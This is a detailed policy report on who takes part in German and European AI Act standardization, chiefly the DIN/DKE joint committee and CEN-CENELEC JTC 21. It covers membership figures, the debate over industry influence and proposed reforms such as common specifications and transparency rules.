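# Who takes part in German AI standardization: the DIN/DKE joint committee and its critics

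## What the German AI committee does and who is known to sit on it

The joint committee on artificial intelligence, NA 043-01-42 GA, agrees on the German position on AI standards. DIN, the German standards institute, and DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technologies, run it together. A standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods experts have agreed on for a product, process or organisation. The most important AI standards come from international and European committees, so the joint committee works mainly as a mirror committee, which means that it follows a larger committee's drafts, agrees on Germany's response and sends delegates.

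DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence* lists the joint committee as the German counterpart of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. DIN also lists it as the counterpart of JTC 21, the joint technical committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 writes the standards that will help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is the main reason people outside the field now care who sits on the German committee.

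### From the law to the vote

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, maintain the quality of their data, let people oversee the system and make it accurate and secure enough. The law states these duties in general terms. Harmonised standards, European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, turn them into technical specifications.

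The European Commission describes the route in its guidance on the subject. It begins with a formal request to the standards bodies, which for the AI Act covers ten topics:

- risk management
- datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers. They can point out where a draft departs from the law, but they do not write the text.

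A finished draft goes to the national standards bodies for comment and a vote, a stage CEN and CENELEC call the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went to enquiry in May 2026, states on its cover that if it becomes a European standard, every member must make it a national standard "without any alteration". DIN could therefore oppose a text and still have to publish it as a German standard.

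A second ballot, the formal vote, normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary exception for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, the bodies skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. A German comment attached to a yes vote therefore no longer changes the version that companies will first use. Influence on that version has to come from the people who take part in JTC 21's drafting, or from a no vote.

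After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity, in the Commission's words, "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". A provider may comply with the Act by another route, but must then show that it complies. The standard is formally voluntary, but many companies will probably treat it as if it were the law. A group that decides which checks a dataset needs therefore decides, in practice, much of what a provider has to do about bias.

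### What a seat on the German committee gives

Experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, which in Germany means through the mirror committee. DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its standards committee for information technology, sets out what it calls the delegation principle, under which the responsible German committees agree on the national position and then send delegates to represent it in the European and international committees. Only experts who actively participate in the German mirror committee can be sent.

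The holder of a seat therefore helps decide how Germany votes and comments, and becomes eligible to go to JTC 21 or SC 42, where the standards are drafted. An organisation without a seat can still respond when a draft goes out for public comment, normally for four months in the case of German standards, but others have already shaped the text by then.

The committee's international work can also reach EU law, though less directly. Agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO standard in full, and European standardisers prefer to start from international standards where these fit. But ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, has different goals and definitions from the quality management system the AI Act requires, and the Commission asked for a new European standard instead.

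### Where the AI Act standards stand in December 2026

That new standard, EN 18286, is so far the only one to have completed the whole route. It sets out how organisations that provide AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

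According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the other harmonised standards were still in development in October. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Some drafts are well advanced, and those on risk management and cybersecurity went to enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, shows that it reached enquiry more than eight months late and gives January 2027 as its publication date. DIN attributes the delay to "größere Schwierigkeiten in der Konsensfindung" (considerable difficulty in reaching consensus), which suggests that disagreement contributed at least as much as workload.

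EU legislators responded by postponing the law's dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals list late standards among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 where the Act lists the use as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety law already regulates. The German committee still has most of the AI Act standards ahead of it and about a year until the first of those dates.

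### The committee's history and rules

The committee is older than the AI Act. ISO and IEC created SC 42 in late 2017, and DIN's *Save-The-Date am 23. Januar 2018 "Künstliche Intelligenz* (2017) invited interested people to the founding meeting of a German counterpart in January 2018. At first the committee belonged to DIN alone. DIN's early slides listed its tasks as mirroring SC 42 and a European focus group on AI, consolidating the German opinion, and proposing topics for new standards. It became a joint body of DIN and DKE in 2021 and had more than 100 experts by November 2022, according to *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* (Höhndorf, 2023), a talk by Lukas Höhndorf, then the committee's deputy chair.

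DIN reports that the committee set up four new working groups in 2024 because of the number of projects and the experts' differing interests. These groups now follow and discuss all the individual projects. The main committee prepares for the plenary meetings of JTC 21 and SC 42 and hosts general discussion of standards policy. Someone who wants to change a clause on human oversight would therefore do better in the relevant working group than in the main committee.

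| Working group | Leader in 2025 | Main international work it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards and conformity | Wei Wei | Foundational standards; schemes for assessing conformity |
| Data | Martin Saerbeck | Data |
| Trustworthiness | Lukas Höhndorf | Trustworthiness; testing of AI-based systems |
| Applications | Stefan Arntzen and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | Use cases; computational approaches; sustainability |

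The division copies the structure of SC 42. European projects have no fixed group, so the committee assigns each one as it comes up. Separate German committees handle AI in medicine, functional safety and natural language processing, so a complete list of the joint committee's members would still leave out some of the people who shape German positions on AI.

The AI committee follows the membership rules of DIN's whole information technology committee. Participation is open to everyone. Each working committee decides its own composition and must balance the representation of all interested parties. A newcomer contacts the DIN employee responsible for the committee and may first attend one or two meetings as a guest. Members have to accept the rules of standards work, pay a yearly contribution to costs unless they come from the public sector, and show that they are authorised by the organisation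 sending them. Because members sit on the committee on behalf of an employer or an association, readers can learn rather little from a list of names without affiliations.

DIN sets no quota for what counts as "balanced". Its description of the membership mentions experts from industry and trade, public administration, research and teaching, and knowledgeable consumer representatives. DIN's *How to participate* adds testing bodies. Neither text mentions trade unions or civil rights organisations, although they may take part under the rule that anyone can. The annual report also calls standardization in Germany a "Selbstverwaltungsaufgabe der Wirtschaft", a task of self-government for business. That description is a little at odds with the duty of balance, at least when the standards put a law on fundamental rights into practice.

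As a rule, a working committee may have no more than 21 members. This is hard to reconcile with Höhndorf's report that the AI committee has over 100 experts.

The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and the joint committee may be one. The larger number may instead include people in the working groups, if each group has its own ceiling, but this explanation fits the current structure better than that of 2022, when Höhndorf gave the figure. A main committee and the current four groups, with 21 seats each, would have 105 seats, which is close to the figure. In 2022 those four groups did not yet exist. Their numbering suggests a single predecessor, a now-dormant group on AI quality and testing, and that group and the main committee would have had only 42 seats. "Experts" may also have included guests and others who received the documents without being full members. DIN does not explain the discrepancy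 in its annual report.

The committee is about as open as DIN claims if it waives the ceiling for everyone who applies, but if it waives it only for some, the sitting members are choosing who may join them.

### Who is on record

DIN names seven office-holders for 2025. Peter Deussen chairs the committee, and Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer and Wei Wei are the deputies. Höhndorf, Wei, Saerbeck, Arntzen and Seyerlein-Klug lead working groups. In the same part of DIN, Deussen also chairs the committee on cloud computing and distributed platforms, and Wei is deputy chair of the one on the internet of things.

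DIN does not list employers beside these names. Höhndorf's slides from May 2023 name IABG, a German testing and engineering company, where Höhndorf managed the programme for assessing the conformity of AI systems. This work gave Höhndorf a direct professional interest in the subject, since conformity assessment is among the topics the Commission wants standards for, and also expertise the committee could hardly do without. DIN's list does not show whether the other six come from large manufacturers, software companies, testing bodies or research institutes, or whether any one sector holds most of the posts.

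The committee has changed its chair and some of its other leaders since 2023, but Höhndorf was already deputy chair then. The chair at the time appears to have been Tarek Besold. DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) places Besold at the company neurocat in May 2021, two years earlier, and lists him as a steering group member for a separate project, the German standardization roadmap for AI. These records don't show whether the new chair comes from a different kind of organisation.

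Even less is on record about members other than the office-holders. DIN's consumer council, the DIN-Verbraucherrat, represents consumers and helps choose the members of the steering committee for all of DIN's information technology work. In a 2023 appeal for volunteers, the council wrote that it contributed to German and European work on AI standards for the AI Act, and that it wanted broader expertise and more people from civil society. The appeal is good evidence that the council was involved in this work, but it does not mention a seat on the joint committee. It also shows that the council thought its resources were too narrow for the number of topics.

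The high-level coordination group for the German AI roadmap is much better documented than the joint committee. DIN and DKE wrote the roadmap with the Federal Ministry of Economics, and the group gave strategic advice on it. DIN publishes the group's members with their affiliations. They include the metalworkers' union IG Metall, the civil society organisation Superrr Lab, the digital industry association Bitkom (represented by someone from IBM), the engineering and car industry associations (represented by someone from Bosch) and the association of the TÜV testing companies. Membership of this group does not show that an organisation has a seat on the joint committee, and the group does not agree German votes on drafts.

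DIN does not appear to publish a list of members for the joint committee. Its page on the dormant working group, *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren*, is typical in naming a contact person at DIN but no members. Anyone who wants to reach a committee chair has to ask DIN's office for the contact details. Privacy may be the reason, but it did not stop DIN from publishing a list for the coordination group. A similar complaint has reached the European level. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed. The request concerns the European bodies and places no obligation on DIN.

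### The recruitment figures

The closest thing to a public breakdown comes from the roadmap. Its second edition, from 2022, drew on more than 570 specialists and identified 122 needs for action, 88 of them for standards bodies. One aim was to bring new AI experts into standards work. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe* (2024) puts their number at 346 as of 4 December 2024. The table lists the figures in the order of the chart's labels, and they add up to 346.

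| Where the recruits came from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 109 | 32% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 59 | 17% |
| Research organisations | 56 | 16% |
| Universities | 51 | 15% |
| Public bodies | 29 | 8% |
| Associations | 23 | 7% |
| Foundations, societies and non-profits | 19 | 5% |

Companies of all sizes supplied just under half of the recruits, and research organisations and universities together supplied nearly a third. Companies are less dominant than one might expect in a field that DIN describes as the self-government of business. The non-profit share is small, and it could include technical societies as well as digital rights groups, because the German label covers any foundation, registered society or charitable organisation. The "associations" could be trade associations or something else.

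Only 85 of these 346 people joined standing committees. The other 261 joined temporary groups, such as ad hoc groups, user groups and those that write a DIN SPEC (a document that is quicker to produce than a full standard and needs less consensus). These temporary groups do not decide the German position on JTC 21 drafts. Not all of the 85 joined the joint committee, since DIN founded several new committees while carrying out the roadmap, on subjects including medicine, language processing and non-destructive testing.

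DIN breaks down the 346 by sector but not the 85, so anywhere from none to all 19 of the non-profit recruits could be among the 85. The count also omits everyone who already had a seat when the recruiting began, including the hundred or more experts of November 2022.

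## The case that industry has too much say over AI Act standards

Critics object that the AI Act leaves questions of fundamental rights to standards committees, where many members work for companies that will have to comply. They generally accept that these companies know a lot about AI. Anyone can read the Act to see what it leaves open, but it is much harder to find out who sits on JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of its members.

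### What the standards have to decide

Under Article 9 of the Act, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable". Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to reduce it. Neither article specifies how much risk or bias is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, pointed out in 2023 that such wording was ambiguous. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, raised the point again in its January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in*. It argued that such questions normally belong to legislators or, when a person's rights have been violated, to judges.

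Suppose a hiring system recommends men more often than equally qualified women. A standard could set a maximum gap between the two groups. It could instead require the provider to measure and record the gap, or merely to have a procedure for considering bias. All three would look like technical requirements, but they would give a rejected applicant very different protection.

Standards bodies tend to write procedural standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could tick every box and comply with the law while "the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 when the group published its investigation, agreed that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

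Harmonised standards have covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices for decades. According to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. People can usually agree on whether a toy caught fire in a test, but they may disagree about whether a hiring system is fair even when they agree on all the facts about it.

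In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) describe a dilemma for the standards committees. If standardisers decide how to handle bias on their own, they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so. If they seek consensus among people with opposed interests, they may never reach it, since experts have not settled how to detect and reduce bias. The article is an opinion piece, and Davis and Schmidt admit that criticising lawmakers' choice to leave the question to standardisers is easier than finding a better one.

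In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) concludes that standards organisations avoid hard choices by writing standards so general that they recycle earlier ethics charters. This differs from the concern that companies will write lenient limits for themselves, but a provider might be content with either result, because even a vague standard can give its users the presumption of conformity. Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before any of the AI Act's harmonised standards had come out, so the finding may not hold for EN 18286 or the later drafts.

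The critics' best example concerns the word "risk". ISO uses it to mean risk to an organisation, whereas the AI Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission confirmed this difference to Corporate Europe Observatory. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that the international definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21 in connection with a law. A definition can evidently decide a question of rights, but members of JTC 21 noticed the problem, which counts somewhat in the committee's favour.

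### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory had to compile its own list of the committee's members, because the secretariat did not answer its request for one and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as taking part, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar material. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardization.

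The search produced 143 names.

| Whom they represent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. That is reasonable if the consultants are there for corporate clients, and some interviewees suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in the national bodies of countries where they have no office. But consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 24 consultants are there for corporate clients.

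The list is also incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so nearly 60 or more are missing. If the true total were 200, the combined share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing people came from them, to about two thirds, if all did. The group sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online. This seems a little generous to the method, since consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a committee seat. The group also could not confirm every person's claim to membership, although several sources thought the list looked accurate.

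The Commission had no official statistics either, but it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It therefore seems safe to conclude that industry has a majority, even if 55% is only a rough estimate. The Commission added that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other safety laws.

The numbers give less support to the group's further claim that the largest technology companies dominate. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US corporations, as many as civil society had. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each. If a few companies dominate JTC 21, their influence must come from what their representatives can do there.

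Gornet offers some evidence on this from interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers have the resources. Academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money for the work, and many find it frustrating. Such interviews can explain how a minority might have more influence than its size would imply, but they cannot measure the size of this effect.

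Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at national mirror committees. Few standards bodies publish who sits on them. In the three committees the group counted, more than half of the members came from industry.

| Committee | Listed members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | No total given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
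| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | No figure given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The group gives no count for Germany. Industry had a majority in all three cases it counted, so a German majority is fairly likely, but its size can't be inferred from the others, and each national committee's make-up depends on its own fees and recruiting. Membership lists can also mislead about who does the work. An officer active in one national AI committee, speaking anonymously, said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

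### One employer in several delegations

Critics are more concerned about the membership rules than about these head counts. A company can join the national standards body of every EU country in which it has a branch. A multinational with offices in Germany, France and Ireland can join three mirror committees and try to get an expert into JTC 21 from each, and the three fees hardly matter to a company of that size. A small German firm with one office can join only DIN. Shrishak explained how a large company could use this advantage: "I would send my best people to Germany, France, and then echo everywhere".

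The advantage is probably greatest in JTC 21's working groups, where experts draft the text. KAN (2026), the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, explains in its magazine *KANBrief* that these experts, unlike delegates, give their own professional opinion and are not bound by the national position. Colleagues from the same company can therefore each speak as an independent expert. One person with long experience of AI standardization described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts defend comments made by a colleague in another country's delegation.

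One well-prepared person can do a lot to shape a country's position if few others have read the drafts. When the investigation appeared, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must follow the agreed national position, however, and holding several seats does not give a company several votes. The evidence that companies coordinate their experts across countries comes from interviews, many of them with critics of the process, and nobody seems to have counted how often it happens. A public list of experts and their employers would help greatly in settling the question.

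Public-interest groups take part by a different route. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardization, recognises four kinds of interest, and the EU funds one European organisation to represent each: ANEC for consumers, the trade union confederation ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. These Annex III organisations can take part in drafting and try to influence the consensus, but they have no vote.

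None of the four works on fundamental rights in general. A group concerned with police use of face recognition or discrimination in lending has to take part another way, for example through a national committee. Taking part in international work is even harder, because ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the Annex III organisations. Yet more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing at the time closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Dornier said that an organisation would have to double its resources to take part at both levels.

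Civil society groups and trade unions do have some influence. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights through the working groups. ETUC also runs the secretariat of a JTC 21 group on inclusiveness, whose newsletter helps outsiders follow the work.

### What German bodies say

German organisations that represent workers and consumers in standards work are more comfortable with the system than these critics are. KAN has the best-documented position. The Federal Ministry of Labour funds it, and employers, employees, the federal and state governments, the statutory accident insurers and DIN share its 17 seats, according to its annual report for 2025 (KAN, 2026).

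In a position paper on AI, KAN (2025) calls standards for product safety necessary and notes that the occupational safety side views them positively. It distinguishes the safety of a product, which is the manufacturer's responsibility, from the protection of workers in the workplace. Most of its requests concern what the existing committees should put in the standards. It wants the AI Act standard on risk management to fit with EN ISO 12100, the established standard for assessing the risks of machinery, and it addresses how explainable AI systems should be and how to deal with their errors.

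KAN may find it easier to trust those committees because the occupational safety side has a power in Germany that other public-interest groups seem to lack. If it cannot get its way in the committee or through comments on a draft, it can invoke the "geschlossenes Votum", or closed vote. If the conditions are met, DIN cannot decide against the occupational safety side, for instance by voting for a European standard that the German side is united in opposing.

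This is a strong right, though other countries could still adopt the standard. Employers are one of the groups in KAN, so a united position presumably needs their agreement. The right also covers only occupational safety, so it would not help a bank customer whom a credit-scoring system had treated unfairly.

The BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations, complains in a position paper reported by KAN that more and more standards projects deal with personnel policy and occupational safety. It argues that these projects intrude on matters that the constitution reserves for employers and unions. Like the civil society critics, the BDA holds that a technical committee has no mandate to settle certain questions, but it uses this argument to protect employers' freedom to run their own personnel policy. The BDA also wants DIN to treat employers' associations as a separate interest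 group, as it does unions. This suggests that unions have a recognised place at DIN, even though DIN's descriptions of its members do not mention them.

The DIN Consumer Council appears to have published no position on corporate influence over AI standards, beyond its 2023 appeal for more people from civil society. KAN names AI as a field where it and the Council might pursue common aims. The Council is also a member of ANEC, which gives it a second route into European work.

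### What the critics want changed

The most detailed proposal comes from a 2025 report by Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* presents them as experts involved in the AI standards work, so their report is better read as an argument from insiders than as an independent measurement of who holds influence.

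Yeung and Shaw propose two tracks. The European standards bodies would keep standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over the drafting where a product affects many groups whose interests conflict with the provider's, or where the need to protect people is politically disputed. It would issue the results as common specifications, technical rules that it can adopt itself in place of harmonised standards. Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act standards on this second track, and want an open procedure in which the public can take part.

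Sorting standards between the tracks is difficult, and they call for further work on the criteria. Most AI Act standards are meant to cover very different systems, so a single standard on risk management might apply both to a factory robot and to software that assesses benefit claims. Gornet's proposal to concentrate on standards for particular uses would make the sorting easier, but it would require many more standards.

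Common specifications would give the decision to a public authority, which answers the objection about legitimacy fairly well but does less about unequal resources. Corporate Europe Observatory itself argues that industry lobbying severely weakened the AI Act, which public institutions wrote. Companies could lobby over common specifications too, so much would depend on how open the procedure was.

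KAN wants harmonised standards to take priority. In its comments on Omnibus IV, a separate package of EU simplification laws, it asked for narrow conditions on when the Commission may adopt common specifications, a transparent procedure and the involvement of interested parties. KAN's *Konsultation der Europäischen Kommission zur Überarbeitung der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012* (2025) defends a clear separation between lawmaking and technical standardization. Yeung and Shaw could accept that principle and reply that the AI Act has already broken it. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warns that extending the use of common specifications before the wider reform of standardization could create fragmentation and uncertainty.

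Yeung saw the standards bodies' missed August 2025 deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. EU legislators postponed the Act's rules instead.

Another possible remedy is to give the Annex III organisations a vote. This would be a considerable change, because votes on European standards belong to national bodies. A more modest option, based on Germany's closed vote, would let the public-interest side block approval when it is united, without taking part in every ballot. To apply this to fundamental rights, someone would have to decide which organisations speak for them. That is harder than in occupational safety, where employers, unions and insurers already have established representatives.

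Such changes would most naturally go into the law that replaces Regulation 1025/2012. The European Commission (2025) announced the revision in January 2025, mainly to speed up standard-setting, though it also promised a more inclusive process. It published its proposal on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

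The proposal would give the critics part of what they want. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that it would place stronger duties on European and national standards bodies, which would include DIN, to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. The article mentions no vote for the Annex III organisations. Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback measure", which is well short of a separate track for politically disputed standards.

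The new transparency rules could matter more. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation, the European standards bodies would have to publish a list of every stakeholder who takes part in developing each standard. If the list included employers, outsiders could see how many experts on a JTC 21 draft worked for the same company. The duty as described applies to the European bodies and other organisations that the Commission designates, so it might not show who sits on the German mirror committee.

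Two days after the proposal for a new standardisation regulation appeared, the European small-business association SMEunited warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that it risked reducing small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

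At the start of December 2026, the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council, and Regulation 1025/2012 remained in force. The AI Act's high-risk rules are due to start in a year, so committees working under the 2012 regulation will probably write the first versions of the standards.

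## The case that open committees need industry's knowledge

Defenders of the present system generally accept that companies are in the majority on JTC 21. The European Commission, replying in writing on 8 January 2025 to figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, called the industry majority "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical" (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). On this view, a committee with few companies would write worse standards because too few members would know what providers can build and test.

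### What companies know

The European Commission expanded on this in February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that private companies are the main users of the finished standards. It therefore considered it reasonable for companies to take an active part in writing the standards.

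Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain how technical the work can get. Many AI models produce different outputs when run twice on the same input. A provider can prevent this in a test by fixing the random seeds and the hardware and software versions, but the test then no longer resembles the conditions in which customers use the system. A standard has to define how much variation is acceptable and how to measure it, precisely enough that independent laboratories get similar results. It also has to specify which changes to a model require a new assessment, since repeating every test after every update could cost too much.

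People who run AI systems for customers are well placed to judge whether such a test would work and what it would cost. University researchers also know a lot about testing, but they rarely have access to a provider's live systems.

Bisconti and Galisai also argue that general AI standards cannot set limits that suit every sector, because tolerance for error depends on each field's risks and regulation and on what society expects. An engineer may know the best way to measure whether a hiring system favours men, but has no special knowledge of how large a gap society should accept. Industry's expertise therefore justifies giving it many seats, but is a much weaker reason to give it a majority when a working group is deciding how much bias to allow.

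The Commission also used this argument against Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal that JTC 21 follow rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to reject the conflict-of-interest rule, but Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted to know who employs the experts and who pays the consultants, and publishing this would exclude nobody. The Commission said that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

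### Open membership and consensus

Defenders also point out that anyone may apply to join a national standards body such as DIN, and that those who don't join can comment on drafts. CEN reports that all its national members make draft national standards available for comment, and that 31 of the members do so through an online platform.

Many people have joined the committees. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries in JTC 21 in May 2025, and over 1,000 in the national mirror committees. These figures probably include everyone involved, since 1,300 people are unlikely to have attended the plenary meeting it describes. CEN-CENELEC call this the widest participation ever in European AI standardization, although the field is young and there is little to compare it with.

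Openness slows a committee's work. In September 2025, the JTC 21 secretariat told national officials that many of the new experts had never drafted a standard. Its presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), listed this among the committee's difficulties, along with the time it takes to include different views and build consensus.

EN 45020, the European standard for standardization vocabulary, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a consumer expert who objects to a clause has no automatic veto. But the other members must try to resolve the objection and can't simply outvote the expert. This protects a minority such as civil society far more than majority voting would.

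Whether an objection can block consensus depends largely on who decides if it is substantial and comes from an important interest. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the convenor, who leads a working group, determines whether it has reached consensus. SBS, the association that represents small firms, rather than a large company, convenes one of the most important groups, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. An objector still has to keep up the opposition through many meetings, which is easier for someone whose employer pays for the time.

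### How many people speak for the public

In its January 2025 answers, the European Commission said that civil society was much better represented in the AI work than in standardization for other product safety laws. It named the consumer group ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The comparison is plausible, but it is a weak test of representation because some of these groups have little reason to work on other products. An equality body, for example, has little reason to join a committee on the flammability of toys.

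A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. Two months before that launch, the Commission had said that industry was the majority.

The membership may have changed, or some kinds of expert may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Both statements could also be true, depending on how the consultants were classified. If all the consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had described themselves as independent, 62% of the people on it would have counted as coming from outside the corporations. The results are on an online platform closed to the public, so outsiders can't check how the questionnaire defined "independent" or how many people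 replied.

JTC 21 created the task group in January 2023 on the initiative of SBS and ETUC. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and someone from ANEC later became co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active participants include the Commission and a few industry representatives.

In CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the task group defines inclusiveness to mean that everyone with a particular interest in a standard can participate effectively and that the committee gives due consideration to what they contribute. The group's newsletter had more than 100 subscribers in July 2024 and about 500 by the time of the Commission's reply. CEN-CENELEC also credit the group with workshops, surveys and other materials. The group planned indicators that would let working groups measure their own inclusiveness, and it proposed several improvements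 after the questionnaire, but these proposals are on the closed platform too. It can only make recommendations, and it has probably done more to help outsiders follow the work than to change who writes the drafts.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

One test of whether the largest companies get their way is the dispute in JTC 21 over which standard should describe the quality management system that the AI Act requires. An anonymous expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

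There was a reasonable case for reusing international standards in Europe, since a company that sells AI around the world would rather maintain one management system than two. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards reuse international clauses where possible, partly because this avoids conflicting requirements and helps suppliers bring supporting tools to market sooner. The large companies also had an advantage inside the committees. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

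Other experts objected that the international standard did not fit the law. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that it "refers to an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act refers to products". The Act does require an organisational system, but the purpose of that system is to make sure that the provider's AI systems comply. A company could have orderly procedures for managing AI and still sell a system that breaks the law. The experts also objected that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation.

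The two sides eventually agreed to start a separate European project and go through the text line by line, following the international standards where they could and departing from them where the Act required it. The dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group agreed unanimously on the draft of the new standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2025.

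Defenders can claim this as a success for consensus. Some of the world's largest companies wanted a particular result and did not get it, which suggests that numbers and money do not settle every question. In the end, nobody in the working group opposed the alternative.

Critics can reply that the objectors had unusually strong support. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act. The Commission's account does not date that ruling, so it is hard to tell how much of the objectors' success came from persuasion and how much from the prospect of rejection. The objectors could also cite the wording of the Act. The Act sets no limit on bias, so its wording does not help someone who thinks a draft permits too much.

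Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 down to keep the work at international level. They offered no proof, and a year of argument is also to be expected when people honestly disagree. But requiring consensus does give power to anyone who can tolerate delay. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late, so a company that wanted more time before the rules applied would have gained from the delay whatever its cause.

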